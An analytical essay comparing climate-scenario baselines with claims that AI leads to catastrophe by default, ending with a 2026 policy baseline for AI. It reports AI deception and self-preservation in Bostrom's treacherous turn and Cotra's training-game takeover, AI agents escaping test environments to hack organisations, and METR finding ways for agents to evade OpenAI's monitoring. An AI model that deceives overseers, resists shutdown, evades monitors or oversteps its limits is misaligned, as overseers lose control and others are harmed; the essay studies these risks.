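None of the seven scenarios describes a world without climate policy. When Riahi and colleagues built RCP8.5, there was little climate policy to leave out. By 2025, a modeller would have had to remove decades of laws and then decide how to treat the technology those laws had helped pay for. The result might be a useful counterfactual, but it could not be a real future. ScenarioMIP covers only plausible futures, and its designers suggest that others produce scenarios of how history might have gone differently.

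The designers instead ask what happens if governments keep, strengthen or undo their current climate policies. The Medium scenario assumes they keep them, which Van Vuuren and colleagues say gives researchers a clearer baseline for judging new policies.

The High scenario describes how progress on the energy transition could be undone. Voters might turn against the transition because they dislike wind farms near their homes or fear for jobs in coal and oil. Renewables might stop getting cheaper if the materials for panels and batteries run short. The designers found that a poor, divided world (the SSP3 storyline) and a rich one that relies heavily on fossil fuels (SSP5) could produce similar emissions. They chose SSP3 because its people would find it harder to adapt, which makes it more useful for studying harm. Researchers can use High to study hardship and high emissions together without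 the old mismatch between SSP3 and a forcing of 8.5.

The Medium and High scenarios come from different models and assume different populations, incomes and technology, so the 0.4°C difference between them is not the warming that repealing the world's climate policies would add. Researchers misread the difference between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 in the same way.

The designers don't present Medium as the "most likely" scenario. Hausfather thinks policies will probably continue to tighten, as they have for two decades, but notes that they can also weaken, as they have in the United States under President Trump. Holding policies fixed is also hard to model, because many have end dates and modellers must decide what "the same effort" means in 2070. The 2022 IPCC chapter compared several studies of current policies and found middle estimates of warming from 2.2°C to 3.2°C. The spread came largely from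 such choices and from differences between the models.

*The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) notes that Medium is warmer than other projections of current policy. Pielke proposes using the range from Medium-to-Low to Medium as a baseline. That seems sensible for anyone who wants to allow for some further policy, but it would no longer be a current-policy baseline. He also claims that this range is below what RCP4.5 was supposed to achieve through aggressive policy. The range is 4.1 to 5.7 watts per square metre by his own figures, so most of it is above 4.5.

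Any current-policy baseline also goes out of date. The previous scenarios used historical data only up to 2015, and several of the years they projected had already passed when the IPCC used them in 2021. The new scenarios match observed emissions up to 2023 and diverge only from 2026, but the policies in the Medium scenario will still be three years old when governments next review progress under the Paris Agreement in 2028.

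### Pielke's claim about SSP3-7.0

Pielke writes that the designers found the older scenarios RCP8.5, SSP5-8.5 and SSP3-7.0 implausible. SSP3-7.0 matters because it is the obvious substitute for researchers who give up SSP5-8.5 but still want a high-warming scenario.

Van Vuuren and colleagues don't mention SSP3-7.0. In their sentence about implausible emissions, they name only SSP5-8.5, and they mention RCP8.5 as its precursor when discussing earlier criticism. Pielke is therefore wrong to present this as their conclusion.

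The claim that SSP3-7.0 is implausible holds up better as an inference. The designers asked for a High scenario with emissions "as high as plausible", and the final version emits about a quarter less than SSP3-7.0. If High marks the upper limit of plausible emissions, SSP3-7.0 exceeds it. But that limit isn't very firm. By Pielke's own count, fossil fuel emissions in High fell by about a fifth within months, from 4,349 billion tonnes in the April placeholder to 3,438 billion in the final version, although the definition of "plausible" hadn't changed. The placeholder was probably not far below SSP3-7.0. The designers also concede that the future might fall outside their range. A researcher could still defend SSP3-7.0 as an unlikely extreme, but would struggle to defend it as a baseline.

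### How much of the fall is progress

The phrase "have become implausible" suggests that SSP5-8.5 was once plausible and that the world has since changed course. Critics say it was never plausible, so dropping it is no achievement. Hausfather, Peters and Forster argue in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026) that both sides are partly right, and estimate how much of the fall each explanation accounts for.

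They needed three figures for warming in 2100. RCP8.5 gave about 4.5°C, and the placeholder version of the Medium scenario gave 2.8°C. For a world without climate policy, they used the average of the no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's 2022 database, which was about 3.5°C.

Total fall: 4.5 − 2.8 = 1.7°C

Correction of an unlikely baseline: 4.5 − 3.5 = 1.0°C

Progress: 3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7°C

About 40% of the apparent improvement is therefore real. Using the later figures of 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5 and 2.9°C for Medium, with the same average of 3.5°C, gives 0.6°C of progress and 1.2°C of correction. Hausfather kept the 0.7°C estimate of progress in September, and the 0.1°C difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the 3.5°C average.

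That average describes what modellers published. It may differ from what would have happened over the past 15 years without climate policy, which Hausfather and colleagues say is unknowable. Some no-policy scenarios have emissions as low as RCP4.5. Policy and cheap technology would have achieved almost nothing if the world had been on one of those paths, but would account for the whole 1.7°C if it had been on the path of RCP8.5. The 0.7°C is a reasonable guess from the middle of that wide range.

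Two estimates made before the Paris Agreement support it. The International Energy Agency put baseline warming at 3.5°C, and Climate Action Tracker, a research group that follows national policies, put it at 3.6°C. Analysts at both probably had similar expectations about coal, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Climate Action Tracker's estimate for policies in force has since fallen to 2.6°C.

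The estimate could be too low or too high. Hausfather and colleagues point out that some of the no-policy scenarios are recent enough to include cheaper clean energy, which would make progress look too small. Burgess and colleagues found that emissions had grown more slowly than projected largely because incomes had also grown more slowly, and counting the effect of a weaker economy as progress would make progress look too large. This second problem may be modest for the century as a whole, because the storyline behind Medium has about the same total world income in 2100 as its predecessor, shared among a billion more people.

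### Why cheap solar is partly a result of policy

The history of solar power shows why policy can't be separated from technology and counted on its own. Hausfather and colleagues, drawing on Greg Nemet's book *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, trace the technology from Bell Labs in the 1950s through US government research in the 1970s to German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s. More recently, huge Chinese investments pushed costs down further. Companies learned to make panels cheaply by making a lot of them, and for years governments paid for much of the demand.

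To build a no-policy baseline, a modeller has to decide which past solar programmes to leave out and guess what solar power would cost without them. Treating cheap panels as luck would lead to the conclusion that climate policy did little, but crediting policy with the entire fall in price would claim too much, since Bell Labs wasn't trying to stop global warming and some of the later government money had other aims too. The Paris Agreement presents the same difficulty, because clean energy would have continued to get cheaper without it, though perhaps more slowly.

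Repealing a policy also doesn't reverse its effects. If every government ended its support for solar power tomorrow, the factories would still exist and engineers would still know how to run them. A world that rolls back its policies from 2026 is therefore in a much better position than one that never had them. Hausfather gives this as one reason why High is so far below RCP8.5, since even with weaker policy, cheap solar, wind and batteries would keep coal from growing as it does in that scenario.

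### The political reaction

On 17 May 2026, nearly six weeks after the paper came out, President Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE" to RCP8.5 in the post claiming that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Right-leaning media quickly repeated the claim. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, found websites calling RCP8.5 "junk science" and a source of "climate change lies". On 19 May, McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) wrote in *Factcheck*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that the claim of an admission was false.

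ScenarioMIP's researchers decided to drop the scenario, so this was not a new admission by the IPCC, which had warned about the "business as usual" label four years earlier. It would have been fair to criticise the researchers and officials who had treated the scenario as the expected future, some of them in US government reports, but Trump criticised the scenario itself.

Hausfather and colleagues found the post ironic because Trump's administration was rolling back climate policy, restricting new clean energy and ordering coal plants to stay open, which is roughly how the High scenario begins.

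Some scientists credited climate action for the change, including Andrew King, a climate scientist at the University of Melbourne and a co-author of the paper. King (2026) put that explanation in the headline of *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*. Going by the 0.7°C estimate, climate action, which Trump's version leaves out, explains less than half of the fall. King's headline doesn't mention the other causes.

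Pielke expects the next argument to be about the climate models. With emissions lower, he predicts political pressure on scientists to find more warming elsewhere, such as in the carbon cycle or in climate sensitivity. The new runs may well produce a wider range of warming. In earlier rounds, every modelling centre used the same preset carbon dioxide concentrations. Centres with suitable models will now calculate concentrations from emissions, so their results will reflect uncertainty about how much carbon forests and oceans absorb. But the designers had proposed this change by 2024, well before Trump's post.

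## What claims of AI catastrophe by default assume about safety work and policy

Climate researchers could argue about RCP8.5 because its designers had published its assumptions, including a population of 12 billion and a tenfold rise in coal use. People who warn that AI will lead to catastrophe by default seldom give so much detail, but the best-known versions of the claim do come with conditions, often in a short phrase that is easy to miss.

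Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these claims with RCP8.5, so critics haven't yet had a chance to find fault with the matches in the table below. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) treats climate change and AI as frightening man-made threats. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, comes closer to discussing baselines. It states that for AI "there is no business-as-usual scenario" because even today's AI will change work and culture as more people adopt it, which is a claim about disruption rather than extinction.

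| Climate | AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Growth in capability | Capability has no agreed unit, and AI can speed up its own development |
| Climate sensitivity | Difficulty of alignment, meaning how hard it is to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend | Sensitivity is a fact about the planet, but the difficulty of alignment depends partly on how developers build the system |
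| Cheap low-carbon energy | Ordinary safety work | A solar panel replaces coal, while safety work can make AI more useful and so speed its spread |
| Climate policy | Regulation | Half a climate policy prevents some warming, but one unregulated developer might be enough for a catastrophe |

The analogy is weakest between emissions and AI capability. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, but more capable AI could either raise or lower the risk, since some researchers hope to use it to make later systems safe. Feedback could also be much stronger in AI. The average carbon-cycle feedback raised the forcing in RCP8.5 by about 3%, whereas the Centre for Future Generations warns that AI systems doing AI research could compress years of progress into months.

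The difficulty of alignment determines how much harm follows from a given level of AI capability, just as climate sensitivity determines how much harm follows from a given amount of greenhouse gas. Climate scientists can check their estimates of sensitivity against more than a century of temperature records. Nobody has any record of controlling systems much more capable than people, so estimates of the difficulty of alignment range from "hardly a problem" to "close to impossible".

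The comparison is still useful because it separates two disagreements that a single probability of catastrophe combines. One person may expect 4°C of warming because they expect heavy coal use, and another because they think the climate is very sensitive. Evidence that coal is declining should change the first person's mind much more than the second's. Similarly, someone may fear AI because they expect developers to be careless, or because they think even careful developers would fail.

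### What Bostrom meant by "absent a special effort"

The best-known early version of the claim comes from the philosopher Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*. In a chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?", he calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of creating a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people in almost every area. By existential catastrophe he means human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of what the future could have been.

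Bostrom's argument has three steps. First, the earliest superintelligence may get so far ahead of everyone else that it can shape the future as it likes. Second, intelligence doesn't guarantee good values. A very capable system could have almost any final goal, and a goal such as calculating the digits of pi is much easier to program than promoting human welfare. Third, nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer threats. People might be a threat to the system, and their bodies contain atoms it could use.

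In the second step of his argument, Bostrom writes that "absent a special effort" the first superintelligence may end up with some arbitrary goal, such as calculating the digits of pi. This step therefore assumes no safety work aimed at the system's goals. On its own, it isn't enough to predict what will happen, because developers will presumably make an effort.

Bostrom anticipated this objection. He admits that it "might seem incredible" for a project to release an AI without strong grounds for trusting it, or for the rest of society to let it. He replies with a story about how both could happen. Over some decades, AI comes to run trucks, factory robots and military drones. Accidents lead to public debate and calls for regulation, but each new generation of machines is smarter and has fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer.

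Researchers then build a much more general system and test it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. It behaves perfectly, but so would a system with dangerous goals, because it would need people to let it out. Bostrom calls the moment when it becomes strong enough to stop pretending the "treacherous turn". By then whole industries depend on AI, earlier alarms have turned out to be false, and the developers have carried out "safety rituals" that make them look responsible without slowing them down.

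Bostrom uses two baselines in one chapter. In his argument he assumes no special effort, while his story includes testing, debate and perhaps some regulation, all of which fail. The story is closer to a forecast, but he offers it only to show "how it could be the case" that a successful approach to safety suddenly backfires, and he doesn't estimate how often that would happen.

Bostrom is similarly cautious about timing. His argument doesn't require AI to be close to a breakthrough, and he calls superintelligence only "somewhat likely" this century. The speed of the last stage matters more to him, because a system that improves slowly would give its rivals time to catch up. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl's egg before anyone knows how to tame an owl. Two or three stay behind to work out how to tame one, and Bostrom doesn't say how the story ends.

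### Cotra's three assumptions

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra 2022) gives a more detailed baseline. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers. Finally, it attempts many kinds of tasks and gets a numerical reward for each, often from a person who judges the work. Training adjusts the model towards whatever earns more reward. Cotra calls this method "human feedback on diverse tasks".

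She argues that AI systems will more likely than not take over from humanity if three assumptions hold. The first, "racing forward", is that companies train the most powerful models they can and don't stop before those models could defeat all of humanity. The second is that the training method keeps working on larger models and harder tasks until AI can advance science by itself. The third, "naive safety effort", is that companies work hard on their models' everyday behaviour but take "only the most basic and obvious actions" against a takeover.

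Cotra considers the assumption about the training method plausible. She makes the other two "not because I believe they are true" but to work out what would happen without further precautions, so that people can discuss which ones to take. Hausfather quotes a similar warning from the designers of the 2011 climate pathways that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of them.

Magma's naive safety effort is far from nothing. Cotra lists six measures that the company could take:

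- hire better-informed people to judge the model's work;
- give the model clearer instructions;
- make it explain its choices;
- train it on a wider range of situations;
- set traps in which it could misbehave, and penalise it if it does;
- look for bad behaviour that earned a reward by mistake, and correct the reward.

According to Cotra, companies were already improving their commercial products in broadly this way. She leaves out methods that nobody had yet used successfully on leading models, such as giving feedback on a model's internal computations instead of its answers. Her baseline for safety work is therefore close to a current-policy baseline: it holds the practice of 2022 fixed and, like any such baseline, will go out of date. But for government action she uses something like a no-policy baseline, since nobody makes Magma stop. RCP8.5 was a similar mixture, which included existing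 air pollution laws but no climate policy.

### Why basic safety measures fail in Cotra's story

Cotra's argument starts from the fact that human judges make mistakes. When a judge is wrong and the model has the right answer, the model gets more reward for agreeing than for telling the truth. Cotra suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex, the model in her scenario, in the 1400s, Alex would have gotten more reward by keeping quiet about the Earth going round the Sun. A model that understands how people train it can learn to do whatever looks best to them, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". Better judges and cleverer traps change what looks best, but a good imitation of honesty still gets at least as much reward as honesty.

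While Magma keeps Alex in the laboratory, this does about as much harm as an employee who flatters the boss. Then Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research. Technology soon changes too fast for people to follow, so they have to judge the results by crude signs such as rising profits. Eventually Alex can get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by earning them. Cotra thinks a model with another goal would have a similar reason to take over, since people could otherwise retrain it or switch it off. If an early attempt fails and Magma penalises it, Alex may just learn to wait for a better opportunity.

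Some people told Cotra that honesty might be a simpler strategy than deception, so training would tend to find it first. She doesn't find this convincing, because training would have to be powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist but too weak to find a strategy that reliably earns more reward. Her reply shows that nobody should count on training to produce honesty, but it is weaker evidence that training will produce deception, because training could fall short of the highest possible reward in many ways.

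If Cotra is right, comparing ordinary safety work to cheap solar power overstates how much that work helps. A closer comparison might be the pollution control in RCP8.5, which deals with power stations' sulphur but not their carbon dioxide. Preventing a model from insulting customers or deleting their files removes the harm that people notice and makes the model easier to sell, but it may do nothing about the risk of a takeover.

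Cotra simplified the timing too. Her story takes place in the late 2020s and moves very fast, whereas in 2022 she expected slower progress, with many specialised models and no clear line between training a system and using it. She thought slower progress would give people more time to develop safer methods, but that her argument would mostly still apply.

She claims that basic measures aren't enough to avoid a takeover, but she denies that avoiding one is "inherently extremely difficult" and leaves open how much more it would take. She also expects that if powerful AI is possible, somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, will race ahead, and everyone else will feel pressure to get there first. In that case, she writes, the assumption of naive safety effort "could turn out to be effectively accurate".

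### Claims about present methods and present policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book's full claim, which is narrower than its title, is that everyone will die if somebody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

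Yudkowsky and Soares predict catastrophe if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods and understanding, however much effort goes into safety. They don't need Cotra's assumption that companies take only basic precautions, because they think a careful company using present methods would also fail. Their prediction doesn't apply if governments prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares urge.

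This conditional claim would become a forecast with two further premises: that somebody will build a superintelligence, and that the science of alignment will stay roughly where it is until they do. The second premise resembles Riahi and colleagues' assumption for RCP8.5 that renewable energy would improve slowly. It could turn out to be just as wrong, but a critic would have to show that alignment research is making the right kind of progress, not just that companies spend a lot on safety.

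Barnett and Scher (2025), two other researchers at the institute, come closer to making a forecast. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they write that "the default trajectory has a high likelihood of catastrophe" and that superintelligence could arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. They count war, misuse by terrorists and permanent dictatorship as catastrophes, so their claim covers more than misalignment. They expect the field to reach superintelligence with "no robust means to steer and control" it.

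Barnett and Scher describe four ways in which governments might respond, and rate the danger of each.

| Future | What governments do | Risk of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | Leave development mostly to private companies | High |
| US National Project | The United States races for global dominance in AI | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival countries slow one another's progress by threatening to interfere with it | Medium |
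| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous development together, and eventually use it | Low |

Barnett and Scher mark Light-Touch as the default and describe it as similar to the present world, which makes it roughly a current-policy baseline. They don't expect it to last, because they think governments will get more involved as AI becomes more important to armies and economies. A claim that relied on Light-Touch alone would therefore be a poor forecast by their own account. But they also rate the risk as high in the National Project, which they consider one of the likelier alternatives.

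Comparing several policies like this is better than relying on one default, and it is close to what the designers of the 2026 climate scenarios did. The ratings are less well supported than the climate figures, since they come from the two researchers' own analysis rather than from a model. The four futures also differ mainly in what governments do, and none of them has developers getting much better at alignment without being forced to.

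A discussion under *The Problem*, another essay from the institute, gives one reason for talking about defaults. Commenters considered what would change if people had three years to work with nearly human-level AI before superintelligence arrived. One comment estimated that a takeover would then be a third as likely. Another said that guesses about such a period have "a pretty low confidence ceiling", and suggested that a similar intuition leads MIRI to speak of "default outcomes". On this view, a default is what someone can predict about the future without guessing how people will respond along the way. The climate modellers held policy fixed for a similar reason.

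### What the optimists include in their default

In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson, who were all relatively optimistic about AI safety. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reports that all five expected AI to improve without sudden jumps. Bergal, who conducted many of the interviews, found that their optimism often came from this expectation and from a belief that people would fix problems as they found them.

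AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* gives the reasons of Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. He gave most weight to the argument that if AI improves gradually, systems will fail in small ways before they can fail in ways that kill everyone, and researchers will learn from the small failures. He also expected more capable systems to be easier to understand, because they would use concepts similar to people's. Finally, he doubted the usual picture of an AI as a fixed goal attached to a powerful intelligence, since the systems he knew looked more like bundles of habits that tended to earn reward.

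Gradual progress can still be fast. Shah expected a system twice as capable as a person to be followed by one three times as capable, then four. He would worry if people used the twice-as-capable system for a few months and then suddenly deployed one that was 10,000 times as capable, because they would have few small failures to learn from.

Shah knew that others expected developers to patch a problem and carry on without fixing its cause. He thought they would cite researchers' habit of using computing power to search for whatever seems to work. As a counterexample, he cited research on fairness, which grew quickly after people noticed that AI systems were treating some groups worse than others. Bergal thought this disagreement was important and suggested studying cases in which technology companies had corrected faults even though it reduced their short-term profit.

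Shah and Bostrom disagree most directly about deception. Shah agreed that if AI caused human extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people first, but he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system doing something similar. Bostrom and Cotra describe why people might not catch one. A capable system has a reason to behave well until deception can succeed, and penalties for failed attempts may train it to wait. Their argument is strongest if the first system that can deceive people can also do it well. If progress is gradual, some earlier systems should deceive people badly enough to be caught. Catching them helps only if developers then do more than train them to deceive better.

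In a newsletter about the interviews, Shah explains why he worried less than most researchers about a race. A developer who cuts corners gains a little more influence over the future, but also a slightly higher chance of dying with everyone else. Shah thinks this is a bad trade for every developer, so all should prefer to be careful. He would worry more if some developers didn't believe in the danger, or if a small lead could bring overwhelming power. By assuming that developers will race, Cotra in effect assumes that one of these exceptions applies.

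Christiano listed several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm: alignment might turn out not to be a problem, a little effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems. Gleave expected hundreds of times more people to work on safety once powerful AI was closer. Hanson thought most early safety work would be wasted because nobody yet had a concrete design to study.

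Shah's default forecast includes a great deal of safety work that nobody had done yet. AI Impacts summarised Shah's estimate of a roughly 90% chance of avoiding extinction from AI systems working against people as holding "without any additional intervention from current longtermists". Longtermists, who included many early AI safety researchers, give great moral weight to the distant future. The forecast leaves out only this small group's extra work, and everyone else can still notice problems, fix them and change their plans.

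Someone could therefore accept both Cotra's claim and Shah's estimate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of catastrophe is 80% if developers stop at basic measures and 2% if they go further, and that there is a one-in-ten chance that they stop. The overall chance is then about 10% (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 2%), so "catastrophe by default" and "safe by default" can describe the same beliefs. Cotra credits Christiano, one of AI Impacts' optimists, with influencing her views on alignment the most.

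### Problems with taking out the longtermists

The optimists' baseline also has weaknesses. Gleave complained in his interview that AI researchers seemed more interested in flashy results than in reliable systems, and doubted they would change until they faced "really strong external or commercial pressures". If some of that pressure has to come from regulators, his baseline assumes policy that didn't exist in 2019.

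It is also hard to say what the world would look like without extra work by longtermists. Shah now runs the team responsible for the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. His team's work could count as ordinary safety work by a large company, or as the kind of intervention that his 2019 estimate left out. Climate modellers had the same trouble deciding which solar subsidies to remove from a no-policy baseline. And if companies fix problems partly because longtermists warned them, they would fix fewer problems in a world without longtermists.

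Fixing problems as they come up may be harder than it sounded in 2019. Shah told Wiblin that Google's Gemini models have to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with some of the others. This gives developers a commercial reason to prefer small patches, though it doesn't show that they will give up on fixing problems.

The table sets the optimists' assumptions beside those of the four claims. Shah represents the optimists because his reasons are the most detailed.

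| Claim | Capability | Developers' safety work | Government action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A superintelligence gets far ahead of everyone | None aimed at its goals in the argument, but tests and "safety rituals" in the story | Too little to stop the project | No date |
| Cotra | Existing training methods scale up until AI could defeat humanity | Basic measures, as in 2022 | Nobody makes companies pause | Story set in the late 2020s |
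| Yudkowsky and Soares | Somebody builds a superintelligence | Any amount, but with methods and understanding like today's | None that prevents it | No date |
| Barnett and Scher | The field reaches superintelligence | No reliable means of control | Four possible responses | 2020s or 2030s |
| Shah | Gradual improvement | Researchers fix problems as they find them | Not specified | Perhaps within two decades of 2019 |

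### When the default is misleading

Critics of RCP8.5 objected to people treating a conditional result as what to expect. The scenario had lost the qualifier "high-emission", and Bostrom's argument has lost its qualifiers in much the same way. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 years on* (2024) summarises one step of it as "The default outcome is (very likely) doom". Bostrom had asked whether doom was the default and answered that it was a plausible default. He wrote in his preface that he had placed each "might" and "probably" in the book "carefully and deliberately".

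Researchers can drop a condition too. Barnett and Scher call loss of control the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon, and refer readers to five earlier works, including Cotra's. Her essay is a good source for how a takeover might happen but a weaker one for how likely it is, because she didn't endorse two of the assumptions her conclusion depends on. However, her title includes the words "without specific countermeasures", and Barnett and Scher have their own reasons for thinking that adequate countermeasures won't be ready.

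A claim that catastrophe is the default can state its condition in a few words. Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, argues that disaster is likely "by default (in the absence of specific countermeasures)" if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI. But such conditions vary a lot in strength. Karnofsky refers to specific countermeasures and Bostrom to a special effort, while Wiblin writes that most people in AI safety expect AI to end up with catastrophically wrong goals "without a massive effort". A few good ideas might count as specific countermeasures without being a massive effort, so a reader who knows only that catastrophe is the "default" can't tell how much work would prevent it.

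Optimistic claims also lose their conditions when people repeat them. A commenter on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* traced three versions of Shah's 90% estimate. The interviewer asked about things going well "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". One retelling gave the estimate as the chance that AI would be safe "without additional intervention", while AI Impacts excluded only interventions by longtermists and considered only one way of going extinct. Someone who saw only the shortest version might conclude that nobody needs to work on safety, although Shah was relying on AI researchers to do a lot of it.

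Hanson told AI Impacts that researchers may have subtle views, but they can't stop thousands of enthusiastic fans from confidently predicting doom. He worried that if those predictions turned out to be wrong, people would stop listening to the researchers too. Riahi could raise a similar concern about how thousands of papers used RCP8.5.

The objection about baselines has much less force against Yudkowsky and Soares. Their claim is about the difficulty of alignment: present methods would fail on a far more capable system however hard developers tried. Listing the safety work that companies already do doesn't answer this claim, just as listing new solar farms wouldn't show that the climate is less sensitive to carbon dioxide than someone thinks. But solar farms would still reduce warming in a very sensitive climate, while more safety work of the present kind would hardly reduce the danger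 if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

One can tell which sort of claim an author is making by asking how much they would lower their estimate if developers doubled their current safety work. Someone who mainly fears carelessness should lower it a lot, while Yudkowsky and Soares should barely change theirs. Cotra's answer would depend on what the extra work was, because setting twice as many traps and paying judges more would only extend the basic measures that fail in her story.

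It is harder to get evidence about how difficult alignment is than about how companies behave. Cotra expects dangerous and safe models to look alike in tests, since both would misbehave less as training went on. Optimists and pessimists could then disagree about whether the training had worked or the models had only learned to recognise tests. Researchers can't safely settle the question by giving a model a real chance to take over the world.

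Even a claim about difficulty must assume something about how much the methods will improve before they are needed. Shah's plan in 2019 was to ensure the safety of systems about ten times as intelligent as people, then ask those systems to help make their successors safe. If that works, the methods available for a superintelligence could be far better than today's. But the plan depends on being able to tell whether the helpers are honest, and Bostrom and Cotra both doubt that good behaviour in tests would show this.

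## What a current-policy baseline for AI would include

Some of the best-known claims about AI catastrophe rest on outdated baselines. Bostrom wrote in 2014, when governments had hardly begun to think about regulating advanced AI, and Cotra assumed that companies' safety work would stay as it was in 2022. The Medium climate scenario could serve as a model for an updated baseline, because it counts the policies governments were officially carrying out in 2025 and leaves out promises. An equivalent baseline for AI in December 2026 would include the laws that officials now enforce and the safety work that companies now do, and would assume that nobody adds to either.

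### European law

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must tell the Commission when they know they are building one, and must assess and reduce its "systemic risks". According to the Commission, its AI Office can now demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, or request a model's withdrawal from the market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

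Few governments have claimed powers over advanced AI as far-reaching as those of the EU AI Office, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, though it is unclear whether the Office has enough staff to use them. The Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", which it had already been holding for a year. Most of the relevant developers have also signed a code of practice on managing AI risks. A current-policy baseline should include the dialogues and the code, but it shouldn't assume large fines or recalls, because the Commission has so far only asked questions in its first big case.

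That case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models attacked three organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves. The AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.

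Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. This question matters more for the baseline than the size of the fine, because in Bostrom's and Cotra's stories the danger begins in the developer's own laboratory, and a law that covers only products on the market could miss it. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, someone building a baseline would need two versions of current European policy.

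### American law

In January 2025 President Trump revoked a mandatory federal requirement from the Biden years. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary arrangement that PPC Land considers similar in structure. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities. The order is not to be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

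A May draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. PBS (2026) reported that Trump had postponed an earlier signing ceremony over concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

American policy as written adds very little to the baseline, but the government intervened within two weeks. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, explains that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models, which returned on 1 July. By late June OpenAI had also limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

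The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, but it was still unpublished when the paper was written in October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

Climate modellers struggle to say what "the same effort" will mean in 2070, but in American AI policy even the current effort is hard to describe. A reasonable baseline would assume that officials still intervene occasionally when a model looks dangerous as a hacking tool. It would not assume that they stop a model because it seems misaligned, since the order calls only for tests of cyber capabilities. The order also provides for access shortly before release, when the developer may already have been using the model internally for months.

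### Safety work without new rules

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the protections they will adopt. They sometimes act on what they find even when this disadvantages them. In April 2026, Anthropic kept a model called Mythos Preview from the public because it could have supplied attackers with unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software, as thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos*.

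Both companies have also let in outside evaluators. Anthropic (October 2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named METR and three other organisations as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

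Outside access has already changed what OpenAI monitors. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for outputs that score well. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI said that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models. Cotra's list of basic measures for her imaginary company, Magma, included no role for outsiders, so her baseline is out of date in at least this respect.

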